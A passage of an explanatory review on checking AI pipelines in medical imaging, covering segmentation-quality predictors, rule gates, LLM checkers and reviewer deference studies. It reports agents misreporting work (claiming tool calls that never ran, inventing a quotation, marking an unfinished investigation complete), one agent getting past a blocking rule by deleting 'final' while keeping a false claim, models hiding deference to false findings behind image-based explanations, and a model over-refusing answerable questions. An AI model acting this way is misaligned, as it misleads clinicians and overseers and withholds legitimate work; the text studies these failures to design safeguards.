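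In *Supervision-Aware Evaluation of MedGemma for Reference-Assisted Radiotherapy Contour Ranking*, Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether MedGemma 1.5, a medical vision-language model from 2026 with 4 billion parameters, could detect severe errors in radiotherapy contours. They moved, shrank, enlarged or stretched the contours of healthy organs in the head and neck. They then showed the model images of each altered contour alongside the expert's original and asked whether there was a severe discrepancy. On 1,719 contours from 12 patients, its AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing.

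Part of the problem was how the model turned what it had processed into an answer. A simple classifier trained on MedGemma's internal state reached an AUROC of 0.78. But a similar classifier that used plain measurements from the images, such as area and overlap, reached 0.75 without any language model. Given the expert's contour, code could have measured the discrepancy exactly. A larger model might well answer correctly, but a builder should test that before relying on its yes-or-no answer about a contour.

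### Giving the general model measurements

An and colleagues tested much stronger models in November 2026, on real errors made by segmenters. The reviewer had to find the slices with errors and draw a box around each error. They tried several versions of their system, SERA, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, and compared them with QCResUNet. The catch rate here counts slices, not whole masks.

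| Reviewer | Flagged slices that had an error | Catch rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra without SERA's additions | 62.5% | 59.4% | 60.9% |
| QCResUNet | 69.4% | 69.6% | 69.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra with organ profiles | 74.1% | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| The same, with a verification step | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Full SERA, reviewing selected slices only | 76.0% | 74.2% | 75.1% |

Without SERA's additions, one of the strongest general models did clearly worse than a trained network. The organ profiles made the biggest difference. Each profile holds the expected brightness and size of an organ, the conventions for outlining it, and a small classifier that scores suspicious regions. SERA uses the profiles to draw initial boxes for the model to examine. The model can zoom in, look at the region from other directions, or measure how the brightness changes across the edge.

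In the verification step, a second call to the same model re-examines doubtful findings without receiving the first call's conclusion. SERA averages the second call's error score with the small classifier's probability. If the classifier gives 0.70 and the second call gives 0.20, the average is 0.45, which is above the 0.30 needed to keep a finding in the report.

The profiles come from scans with reference masks, so SERA needs labelled cases just as a trained predictor does. It also performed poorly on much the same tasks as QCResUNet. SERA's F1 score was 85.7% for the spleen on CT but 61.0% for the pancreas on MRI, where QCResUNet scored 55.8%.

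### Judging a corrected mask

When a reviewer rejects a mask, the system may produce a new one. Deciding whether the new mask is better seems to be much harder than recognising a difficult case. *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four 2026 models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models wrote their own segmentation programs and then revised the masks by looking at them.

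The models changed the mask in 2,107 cases. They rated the new version higher in 91% of these, but the Dice score rose in only 50%. In one case, the rating rose from 45 to 65 out of 100 while the Dice score fell from 0.85 to 0.46. The ratings were more useful for comparing different patients, where they had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the true scores. A clinic could use the ratings to decide which cases a person should review first, but not to approve a correction.

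Revision still helped on balance. It raised 569 failed masks to a Dice score of at least 0.5 and pushed 185 acceptable ones below that. The models could draw better masks but often failed to recognise them. In matched tests, they rescued 85% of failed masks when they received the true Dice score after every attempt, compared with 30% by looking alone.

Training a predictor didn't fix this. The models built their own Dice estimators, whose rank correlations with the true scores were 0.66 to 0.88 across a whole set of masks but only 0.25 among revisions of the same case. SegAE's correlation of 0.902 also comes from a wide mix of masks, so it doesn't show that SegAE could choose between two similar corrections. A reviewer that compares masks from other models might be less biased than these models were about their own revisions. Until someone tests that, a cautious system would keep both masks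 and refer the case if they lead to different measurements.

### When a true mask leads to a wrong answer

The model writing the answer may use a mask poorly even after the mask has been approved. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (November 2026) tests this with Mask-Evidence MedVQA, a set of 2,494 questions about breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, polyps and kidney CT. Each question comes with a reference mask of the relevant region but can also be answered from the image alone, so comparing a model's answers with and without the mask shows the mask's effect.

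The paper reports these changes for Qwen3.5-9B, a small 2026 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on medical questions. As a control, the same model chose between two answers it had generated without a mask. The percentages are shares of all questions.

| Images | What the model received | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | True mask | 8.1% | 5.7% |
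| Chest X-rays | No mask, second attempt | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Polyps | True mask | 12.5% | 6.0% |
| Polyps | No mask, second attempt | 6.5% | 6.0% |

The model changed some right answers to wrong ones when it was given a true mask, but it also did this on a second attempt without one. On polyps, the two rates were identical, so the mask may have done no harm beyond the model's normal inconsistency. On chest X-rays, the model changed an extra 2.4% of answers from right to wrong with the mask. In both cases, corrections outnumbered new errors.

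Bad masks were more clearly harmful. In a related test with 1,564 questions, the researchers grouped a segmenter's masks by their true Dice scores. Adding the mask raised accuracy from 75.6% to 79.3% when the score was at least 0.9, and from 75.2% to 77.8% when it was between 0.7 and 0.9. Below 0.7, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 60.2%. Withholding masks with a low predicted score could therefore help if the predictor is good enough at identifying bad masks.

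In the complete system, which chooses whether to accept an answer based on the mask, replacing the segmenter's masks with true ones raised accuracy on these questions only from 80.4% to 80.8%. A rough mask is often enough to direct a model to the right area, but it isn't accurate enough for measuring a cup-to-disc ratio, as the example of the 50-pixel cup with a Dice score of 0.80 shows.

The drawing style also affected accuracy. Compared with a coloured overlay, cropping the image to the mask raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by 9.7 points on chest X-rays but lowered it by 7.5 points on polyps. Using an arrow instead of the overlay lowered accuracy on all seven datasets compared. The researchers also trained a model to pick a style for each question. When its training included chest X-rays, accuracy on them was 71.8%, compared with 64.1% with the overlay. When it was trained only on the other three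 types of image, accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 70.0% for the best single style.

### Choosing a trained predictor or a general reviewer

For a structure that a clinic segments every day, a trained predictor is the better main check if the clinic has enough masks with expert references to train and test it. QCResUNet beat GPT-6 Astra when the general model had no organ profiles. Outside medicine, in *Audit After Segmentation* (2026), a model trained to judge video masks also did better than general models, including Gemini 3 Flash. The untrained Checker still accepted about a fifth of the wrong disc and cup contours, so an eye clinic with suitable photographs would have good reason to train a predictor of the error in the cup-to-disc ratio.

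A predictor is also much cheaper than a large language model. SERA with GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.46 per slice reviewed, or roughly $9 for a scan with 20 suspicious slices. GPT-6.1 Terra, the cheapest model that An and colleagues tried, would cost about $0.55 for the same scan, with an F1 score of 71.9%. The predictor SegAE needs only a fraction of a second on a graphics card to check a whole 3D mask.

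A general reviewer is more useful for explaining what is wrong. SERA correctly identified whether tissue was missing or wrongly included in 82.0% of cases, compared with 61.2% for QCResUNet, and its boxes matched the errors more closely. SERA also gives its evidence and the most plausible alternative explanation, so a radiologist can check the finding quickly. When a clinic has no predictor for a structure, a general model may be the only automatic check besides geometric checks and a second segmenter, but the clinic should expect it to find large errors more reliably than small ones.

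If a predictor and a general reviewer are both available, the predictor can choose which masks the general reviewer examines. Selecting slices this way cut SERA's use of tokens (the units of text and image data that providers charge for) to about a thirtieth, but lowered its F1 score from 78.5% to 75.1%. The general reviewer can't catch errors in masks it never receives, so a person should also check a random sample of the masks the predictor doesn't select.

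## Checking completeness and workflow adherence

An accurate retinopathy grade and cup-to-disc ratio can still mislead the doctor if they come from the wrong eye, or if the system never produced another result the doctor needed. Ordinary code can find many of these faults without examining an image, by comparing a record of what the system planned with a record of what it did.

### Comparing the plan with the log

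The plan should list each step with its tool, the photograph to use and the output to expect. The log should list each tool that ran, the file it ran on, whether it finished and what it returned. The software that runs the tools has to write the log, because a language model's account of its work can be false. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants that deal directly with patients, found that some agents reported completing tool calls that never ran. Most of these agents used Qwen3-Next-80B or Qwen3-235B, two open models from 2025. Stronger models had subtler faults, such as passing on a tool's output without checking it against the patient's request.

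Suppose the doctor asks about diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma in the patient's right eye, and the record holds a photograph of each eye.

| Planned step for the right eye | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check image quality | Ran on the right-eye photograph, returned "adequate" | Passed |
| 2. Grade retinopathy | No entry | Skipped |
| 3. Detect lesions | Ran on the right-eye photograph, finished without an error, returned a blank output | No result |
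| 4. Outline disc and cup | Ran on the left-eye photograph, returned two masks | Wrong eye |
| 5. Calculate cup-to-disc ratio | Ran on the masks from step 4, returned 0.45 | Invalid input |

For each planned step, the code looks for a log entry with the same tool. It then checks that the patient, examination and eye match, that the tool finished, and that the output has the correct format. Finally, it rejects any result calculated from a rejected one. Without this last rule, step 5 would pass, because the calculation ran as planned and 0.45 is a normal ratio.

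The blank output in step 3 is ambiguous if the detector also returns a blank when it finds no lesions. A language model could then mistake a failed run for a healthy retina, much like the agent that reads a failed CT tool's output as "no nodules". Making the detector return an explicit count, such as "0 lesions", fixes this because a blank then always means the detector failed.

The eye comparison relies on labels, so it misses a left-eye photograph that the technician filed as the right eye. For fundus photographs, code can also compare the label with the position of the disc mask and flag a mismatch. In a standard photograph centred on the macula, the area of sharpest vision, the disc appears to the right of centre in a right eye and to the left in a left eye.

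A comparison that is too strict will flag harmless differences. It doesn't matter whether the lesion detector runs before or after the grader, so the code should enforce an order only where one step uses another's output. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which rules that compared agents with a single reference path penalised valid alternatives. The planner may also have a good reason to change its plan partway through. The system should then save the new plan before running it, because otherwise the planner could rewrite the plan afterwards to match any log.

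### Checking the results against the question

Checking completeness requires a separate list, based on the doctor's question. Here the list would contain a retinopathy stage and a cup-to-disc ratio, both for the right eye and from today's photographs. A clinic can write such lists in advance for its common questions.

Code then checks that each required result exists, that it belongs to the right patient, examination and eye, and that the conclusion cites it. To make the citations checkable, every result needs an identifier, and the draft has to attach one to each claim. If the draft gives a ratio of 0.45 for the right eye but cites result 5, which came from the left-eye masks, the code can trace the citation and reject the sentence.

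Language models are much less reliable at noticing that something is missing when they aren't given a list of what should be present. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could tell what had been removed from a text, and they did poorly. They did worse when less was missing, which is a concern for a medical report that lacks only one result. Marking the gaps with placeholders improved their performance substantially.

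*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds a similar weakness in language models that review AI-written clinical notes. When a panel re-checked suspected errors, it upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses, compared with 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A judge can quote a wrong dose but has nothing to quote for an omission. The paper points out that a judge of clinical notes can't use placeholders, because anyone who knew where to put them would already know what was missing. In a diagnostic pipeline, however, the question determines the required results, so the system can give the reviewer a form with an empty field for each one. Even for clinical notes, an automated search for a better judging prompt produced instructions to work through a list.

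### Why a bad plan can pass

If the plan never included the segmenter, the log can match the plan even though the ratio is missing. Only the list of required results will show the omission. Neither the log nor the list will show that a tool is unsuitable if its output is in the right format. For example, Pan and colleagues' system selected a retinopathy grader to recognise venous beading, and the grader could have run without error and still been useless for that purpose.

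Jia and colleagues use separate language-model judges for the quality of a plan and for adherence to it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) as both judges on 59 runs by agents that answered general questions, mostly by searching the web. Human annotators had found 281 errors in these runs. The adherence judge caught 89% of the 65 errors that involved departing from the plan, and the plan-quality judge caught 71% of the 14 that involved a poor plan. With only 14 errors, the second figure is very uncertain.

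The judges' precision was low, at 52% for adherence and 37% for plan quality. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to real errors that the annotators had missed. However, the published accuracy figures fit a calculation that covers only the 281 known errors. If so, the "false" flags were real errors that the annotators had put in another category, and the test didn't measure how often the judges flag a run with no errors.

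The full set of specialised judges found 95% of the errors, while a single judge looking for every kind of error found 55%. The set had several chances to notice each error, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls. Still, a builder who wants a language model to assess the plan should probably ask for that separately rather than in one long checklist.

### What code can settle

A rule can check anything the system stores in a separate field, such as the eye, the date, the unit or the version of a report, but not whether a sentence means the same thing as its source.

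Fixed rules can still do a lot of the checking. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) analysed the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks for AI agents, including one for customer service and one with a simulated health record. Fixed rules could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as validating a tool call before it runs. When the requirements appeared only in the agents' instructions, agents broke ones that rules could have enforced in 20% to 78% of tasks.

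Adding the rules did not reduce the share of tasks agents completed, and in some cases the share rose. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because a blocked agent receives a clear reason and can try a safe alternative. A better model also helps, but less predictably. Replacing GPT-4o (2024) with GPT-5 (2025) reduced the share of customer-service runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

The 74% figure probably doesn't apply to diagnostic tools. A rule like "Do not cancel a flight that has already departed" is easy to turn into code, but no field in the system records whether a contour follows the true edge of the cup.

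### Evidence checks and gates in EchoMERIT

*EchoMERIT*, the heart-ultrasound system from November 2026, applies this approach to a whole specialty. Its planner calls heart-measurement tools, a calculator with 16 formulas and a library of 19 guideline rules. For each result, the system records what the tool measured, the value, the unit and the tool's name. An answer must cite the records it relies on.

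The first stage, an evidence audit, runs each time a tool returns a result. Code checks the inputs and the output format, then compares five pairs of related measurements. For example, it flags a difference of 10 percentage points or more between two tools' values for the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber ejects with each beat. The audit also looks for evidence about the wrong part of the heart. These checks follow fixed rules, but a small neural network also estimates each tool's error and can correct the value.

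The second stage runs on the draft answer. It consists of eight groups of rules, called gates, which respond in one of two ways:

- **Retry.** The planner may have left out a formula or guideline check, cited a record that doesn't exist, confused centimetres with millimetres, or declined a question it could answer. It receives a specific message, such as a reminder that a guideline check is missing, and has up to two more attempts.
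- **Refuse.** The question may concern a condition that the tools don't cover, or the necessary images or numbers may be absent. The code then replaces the draft with a refusal.

Unit errors are a good example of why code suits this work. Relative wall thickness is twice the thickness of the heart's rear wall divided by the width of the chamber, so a 1.0 cm wall and a 5.0 cm chamber give 0.40. If the planner enters only the wall in millimetres, as 10, the result is 4.0, which a simple range check would catch. If it enters both in millimetres, the ratio is still 0.40, but the heart's mass would be about a thousand times too large because its formula cubes the measurements. A rule that compares the unit fields catches both mistakes every time.

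In one diagnostic run, the question was about the pulmonic valve, which the tools don't cover, and the planner used evidence about the tricuspid valve instead. A gate rejected the draft, and the planner then declined to answer.

The design is weakest after two failed retries, when the system releases the draft and logs the event. The log helps a developer but doesn't warn the clinician who reads the answer. A clinic would do better to hold the draft for a person to review, or at least to print the failed check above it.

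### What the gates improved

The main test had 242 questions about full ultrasound studies from 48 patients. The tools could answer 210 of them, and the right response to the other 32 was to refuse. The planner was Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. An answer counted as correct only if it also cited relevant evidence. In the table, "memory" means written notes, prepared from other patients, on how the tools tend to err and which steps each kind of question needs.

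| Version | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions refused | Invalid tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and tools | 54.8% | 22 of 32 | 0.56 |
| With the rules | 54.8% | 32 of 32 | 0.61 |
| With memory | 63.8% | 29 of 32 | 0.16 |
| With memory and the rules | 63.8% | 32 of 32 | 0.14 |
| With memory and a language-model verifier | 63.3% | 29 of 32 | 0.18 |

On this test, the rules for checking formulas and units improved refusals but did not change the share of answerable questions that the planner got right. Giving the planner the procedure beforehand, through the memory, improved accuracy much more than checking its work afterwards.

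Even the gain in refusals may be specific to this planner. Two larger models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, refused all 32 questions without the rules. Qwen3-8B also refused all 54 questions beyond the tools' scope in an outside collection without the rules. The perfect score on the main test is also less surprising than it looks, because the unanswerable questions were exactly the kind that the gates detect.

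Patients' height and weight are examples of inputs that code should look for. At least 21 questions in that outside collection asked for the volume of the left atrium relative to body size, but the collection includes neither measurement.

*EchoMERIT* argues against language-model critics because they share the planner's failure modes and so can overlook the same unit swap, omitted equation or mismatched citation. The table's last row gives results for a verifier that ran on the same Qwen3-8B as the planner. The version with this verifier refused no more questions than the version without one and got slightly fewer answers right. It also took 2.76 seconds per question, compared with 1.96 for the fixed rules.

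Shared blind spots could explain this result, but so could a weak verifier, even one whose mistakes were quite different from the planner's. Using one small model in both roles is also the setup most likely to support the argument. The difference in overall accuracy between the rules (68.6%) and the verifier (66.9%) could easily be due to chance.

In another experiment in the paper, Qwen3-VL-8B answered the questions directly from video frames. It refused 7 of the 32 unanswerable questions and 92 of the 210 answerable ones. When its prompt included a full description of what the system covered, leaving the model to apply the scope list itself, it refused all 32 unanswerable questions but also 155 of the answerable ones. A stronger model might do better, but looking something up in a list doesn't require one.

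### A test of rules and a checker on radiology records

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most direct comparison of rules alone with rules plus a language model. Its agents read only reports, letters and logged events, all in German. They had no scans to inspect and no classifiers or segmenters to call, so the results don't show whether a checker can spot a bad segmentation mask.

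The researchers built 48 synthetic scenarios, 16 for each of three tasks. In the first, the agent recorded a finding and whether anyone had told the referring doctor. In the second, it drafted the radiology part of a tumour board document, which a group of specialists uses to plan cancer treatment. In the third, it updated the status of a recommended follow-up scan. The full set had 91 versions, because 43 scenarios also had a version with one misleading document, such as a transfer letter that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

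Six agents attempted every version under three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 episodes. Two of the agents ran on commercial models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four ran on open models: Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. All six models were in use in October 2026. The safeguards built on one another:

1. **Permissions only.** Standard software checks confirmed that the agent had the right to act, that its input was valid and that the patient was the same throughout.
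2. **Rules.** Eleven further rules tested, for example, whether a cited source existed, was current and belonged to the same patient and examination, and whether the log contained an event that the agent claimed had happened.
3. **Rules and a checker.** A language model, Gemma-4-31B, also reviewed each entry that passed the rules. It looked for overstated certainty, wrong negation, wrong timing, contradictions between sources and, when the agent reported the task complete, omissions.

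The safeguards acted just before the agent saved something to the record. If they blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry up to twice. Separate code then compared everything saved with a reference that three radiologists had agreed on. The main outcome was the share of episodes with at least one high-severity error, one that could immediately affect care, such as recording a treatable finding on the wrong side.

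| Safeguards | All episodes (95% interval) | No misleading document | Misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7–26.2) | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| Rules | 16.7% (11.0–22.3) | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| Rules and checker | 13.2% (8.0–18.4) | 8.3% | 17.4% |

Together, the rules and the checker lowered the error rate by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. The checker accounted for 3.5 points of this (0.7 to 6.3). The rules accounted for 2.8 points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5, so their effect is less certain. These estimates pool the six agents, an analysis the researchers call exploratory. The effect was too small to establish for any single agent.

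The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards did. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes, a lower rate than any of the other five agents had with both safeguards.

The reduction also looks smaller when medium-severity errors are included. In an average of the published figures for the six agents, the share of episodes with a medium- or high-severity error fell from 36% with permissions only to 34% with the rules and 31% with both. The study usually rated a missing finding as medium, so the main outcome leaves out most omissions.

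### What the rules caught and what the checker added

In one scenario, a CT scan showed an unexpected clot in the lung, and the record didn't show that anyone had told the referring doctor. The previous day's X-ray report described fluid around the lung and recorded a phone call about it. GLM-5.3 added the fluid to the CT summary as a communicated finding, which could have led a reader to think the doctor already knew about the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report was from a different examination. The agent removed the statement and asked that someone tell the doctor about the clot.

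Another scenario involved a lung nodule that had grown from 12 to 17 mm. The latest report recommended a biopsy, but the agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, tried to record the investigation as complete. A rule blocked the entry because one source belonged to the wrong examination, and the checker also flagged a quotation the agent had invented. The agent then quoted the report correctly but still marked the investigation as complete, so the checker blocked the entry again because the recommended biopsy contradicted that status. A text search could have caught the invented quotation, but catching the contradiction required understanding the report.

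The safeguards also blocked many entries unnecessarily. With both safeguards, only 191 of 595 blocks (32%) stopped an entry that would have broken the reference. With the rules alone, 71 of 196 (36%) did. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejected any status that the designers hadn't defined a check for. Most of the statuses it unnecessarily rejected were ordinary statements that a task was complete, so better definitions would have avoided many of these blocks. The checker's unnecessary blocks have no such simple cause.

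The blocks didn't measurably reduce the share of tasks that the agents completed correctly, which was 60.1% with permissions only and 64.9% with both safeguards. But in one episode, the safeguards unnecessarily blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, and the agent never saved it, although the episode had no high-severity error. In a hospital, each unnecessary block would require another attempt or take up someone's time. The effect of such false flags on the whole system depends on how often the tools are wrong.

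A justified block didn't always fix the problem either. High-severity errors remained in 41 of the 170 episodes (24%) that had at least one justified block. In one of these, an agent wrote that a clot in the lung was "definitely absent" and attributed this to a final report. The agent had relied on an older scan from another hospital, and the department's own report was still a draft. A rule blocked the entry because no final report existed. The agent deleted the word "final" and saved the rest, so the record still ruled out the clot.

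A wrong statement can have a valid citation if the document it cites is misleading. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant episodes, whether or not they later made a high-severity error, and 58% of the wrong statements they wrote in those episodes cited it. A rule that checks only whether a source exists, is current and belongs to the right patient will miss these statements.

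### A larger checker

Eminovic and colleagues also replaced Gemma-4-31B with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for the two agents that ran on local computers. High-severity errors occurred in 18.2% of episodes with Claude and 16.1% with Gemma. The safeguards blocked 135 actions with Claude and 240 with Gemma, but a similar share of the blocks was justified (28% with Claude and 32% with Gemma).

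The researchers conclude that the remaining errors came from misleading content that looks well supported, not from the checker's lack of ability. That is plausible, but they tested only two agents, with one run each. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.3 points fewer errors with the larger checker to 8.4 points more, so the larger checker might still bring a worthwhile improvement.

The same experiment gives a little evidence on whether a checker misses errors made by the same model. When Gemma-4-31B was the agent, it was also the original checker. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker lowered that agent's error rate by only 2.1 points, with an interval from 10.0 points lower to 5.9 points higher. If using the same model in both roles did harm, the study was too small to detect it.

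The choice of checker mattered during development. The researchers first tested candidate models on 20 sequences of correct actions. Gemma-4-31B approved 16 or 17, depending on the run, while Qwen3-30B approved 12 and gpt-oss-120b only 8. Although gpt-oss-120b was the largest of the three, it was too strict about completeness, which is another reason to give a reviewer an explicit list of what an answer needs.

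### Dividing the work between code and the reviewer

For an imaging pipeline like the eye clinic's, a sensible division would be:

| What to check | Who should check it |
|---|---|
| Every planned step ran and returned a valid output | Code, using the log |
| Each result belongs to the right patient, examination and eye | Code, using file labels and, for fundus photographs, the position of the disc |
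| Every required result exists, with the right unit and a possible value | Code, using the list for that type of question |
| Each claim cites a current result, and each quotation matches its source | Code |
| The required list fits a question written in free text | Reviewer |
| The planned tools can answer the question | Reviewer, using the tool descriptions |
| The cited result supports the claim, with the same certainty | Reviewer |
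| One of two conflicting sources is wrong | A person, after the reviewer points out the conflict |

Coded rule checks should run before the language model reviews a draft. *EchoMERIT*'s checks take less than a millisecond, and there is no reason to pay for a language model to review a draft that cites the wrong eye. The model should receive the check results with the draft so that its review can focus on meaning.

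In the radiology study, 45% of the high-severity errors arose when the agent wrote its document and 55% when it reported the task complete. None arose while it was gathering information. A system therefore needs a check before it saves a draft and another before it closes the case, but the planner can look up records without checks.

After a block, both the code and the reviewer should examine the whole revised draft, along with the reason for the block. The agent satisfied the rule by deleting "final", but a reviewer given the reason for the block could have checked what still supported the claim that there was no clot. If the draft fails again after the last permitted attempt, the case and the objection should go to a person.

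## How the reviewer itself goes wrong

Code can check the log and the labels, but the reviewer still has to judge the contours, the findings and the wording of a draft. It can get these wrong even when it has the photograph, a precise instruction and a list of required results. It may accept a claim instead of checking it, reach a verdict that doesn't depend on the relevant part of the image, judge its own model's work too leniently, or miss an error for the same reason the model it checks made it.

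### Deferring to a tool or a doctor

The reviewer might estimate a cup-to-disc ratio of about 0.45 from the clinic's photograph, then receive the segmenter's value of 0.70. If it drops its own estimate and approves 0.70, the review has added nothing.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with four Claude models and 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone. It then received a false finding that contradicted the correct answer, and answered again. In one condition, the false finding came from an image-analysis tool the model could call. In the other, the same claim appeared in the conversation as a quotation from a radiologist. The table counts only questions the model first answered correctly.

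| Model | Right at first | Gave up the right answer after the tool's claim | Gave it up after the radiologist's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The newer models may defer less to tools but still defer to doctors, or they may tend to agree with whatever a user writes. The results fit both explanations because the tool's claim came as structured data that the model had requested, while the radiologist's came as ordinary text that it hadn't. Roy and colleagues say that separating the two explanations would take two more conditions: a tool's claim written as ordinary text, and a radiologist's claim retrieved through a tool. Until someone runs them, a builder who pastes tool results into the reviewer's prompt as sentences can't assume that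 the lower rates apply.

The tool condition also understates Claude Sonnet 5's deference, because the model didn't call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases and so never received the false claim in them. In the other 8, it gave up the right answer 3 times (37.5%). That rate is more relevant to a reviewer, which always receives the tool's output.

The researchers stopped this small pilot at 20 of a planned 251 questions, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points on each rate. The direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant only for the two newest models. The tool was also a simulation that returned the opposite of the truth.

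Telling the models to verify automated findings against the image seemed to help, though none of the changes was significant after correction for multiple tests. The share of right answers that the models abandoned fell from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5, and stayed at 7.7% for Opus 5. The instruction is easy to add, so it is worth including, but Haiku 4.5 still abandoned half of its right answers.

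The models' explanations almost never mentioned a conflict with the false claim. Another language model checked them and found no such mention in ten of the eleven groups of abandoned answers, and two among 13 explanations in the other. Most explanations cited the image instead. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally domed diaphragm with "no flattening to suggest hyperinflation". After the false claim, it described the same X-ray as showing "hyperexpanded lungs with loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". Anyone who read only the second explanation would have taken it for a careful reading of the image.

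Deference therefore has to be detected from the verdicts. One way is to make the reviewer record its own reading before it receives the tool's output, and have code flag any case where the reading changes afterwards. Human review may not be a reliable safeguard either. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers got 79.7% of their ratings right when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

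### Reporting a lesion that has been erased

A reviewer can also confirm a finding because the question mentions it, or because the rest of the image looks like a place where such findings occur. Ordinary accuracy tests can't reveal this, since the answer is right whether or not the reviewer used the lesion.

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to erase lesions from 219 images, including colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays and brain scans. Each image came with an expert outline of a lesion, and the software filled in the outlined area to match its surroundings. As a control, the software filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Without that control, a model that answered "absent" whenever an image looked altered would have seemed to base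 its answers on the lesion.

The main score is the evidence sensitivity gap:

gap = share of erased images where the model denies the lesion − share of control-edited images where it denies the lesion

The gap is the rate at which a model denies the lesion on the erased images minus the rate on the control-edited ones, with referrals counted as denials. Rates of 60% and 12% give a gap of 0.48. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero.

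The study tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as several small open ones. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Correct when the lesion was present | Reported the erased lesion | Reported a finding on an unedited image without one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
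| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| Lingshu-7B (small, open) | 52.7% | 32.0% | 12.5% | 0.416 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small, open) | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% | 0.338 |

All nine commercial models were correct on 83% to 89% of the images with a lesion, but they also reported a lesion in 41.1% to 61.6% of the images from which it had been erased. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost equally accurate on the images with a lesion, but differed by 20 percentage points on the erased ones.

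The models' answers did depend partly on the image. When the researchers replaced it with a plain grey rectangle, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all nine outputs included a request for a better picture. Something else in the images with the lesion erased must have prompted the answer, such as the surrounding tissue, a surgical instrument, traces of the edit or remnants of the lesion.

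Traces of the lesion left in the erased images explain some of these reports. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images had been edited, checked 36 of the erased images and still saw the finding in 16, so the headline figures are not error rates. But on the 20 images they judged clear, the nine models still reported the lesion 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%). These results are interim, and only one specialist checked each image.

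A warning, worked examples, higher resolution and the highest reasoning setting did little to help three of the commercial models, which still reported 36.8% to 66.2% of the erased lesions. A more specific question may help. For erased polyps, the nine models reported a finding in 26.9% of cases when the question named a polyp and 52.4% when it asked about any abnormality. However, the two questions were asked about different images, and "yes" to the general question could be correct if the image showed another abnormality.

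The models in this study were answering questions, not reviewing a tool, but an image with its lesion erased resembles a case where a detector has marked normal tissue in a place where a lesion would be unsurprising. *Verification Mirage* reports a test closer to review. After a model had accepted an answer, the researchers replaced the image with the most similar one in the same collection. The models still approved 70.4% of the answers they had correctly accepted and 66.4% of those they had wrongly accepted. Some replacements may have shown the same finding, but an approval that stays the same when the image comes from a different patient is weak evidence about the first patient.

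Training can reduce the problem on edited images without solving it on real ones. Gurram and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on erased and control-edited images to produce MedScope-4B, which reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, with a gap of 0.758. On 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without, its gap was 0.243, the same as before training. In a new test set, it also missed the collapsed lung in all 100 X-rays that showed one, having seen almost no examples in training.

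### Scoring the caption instead of the picture

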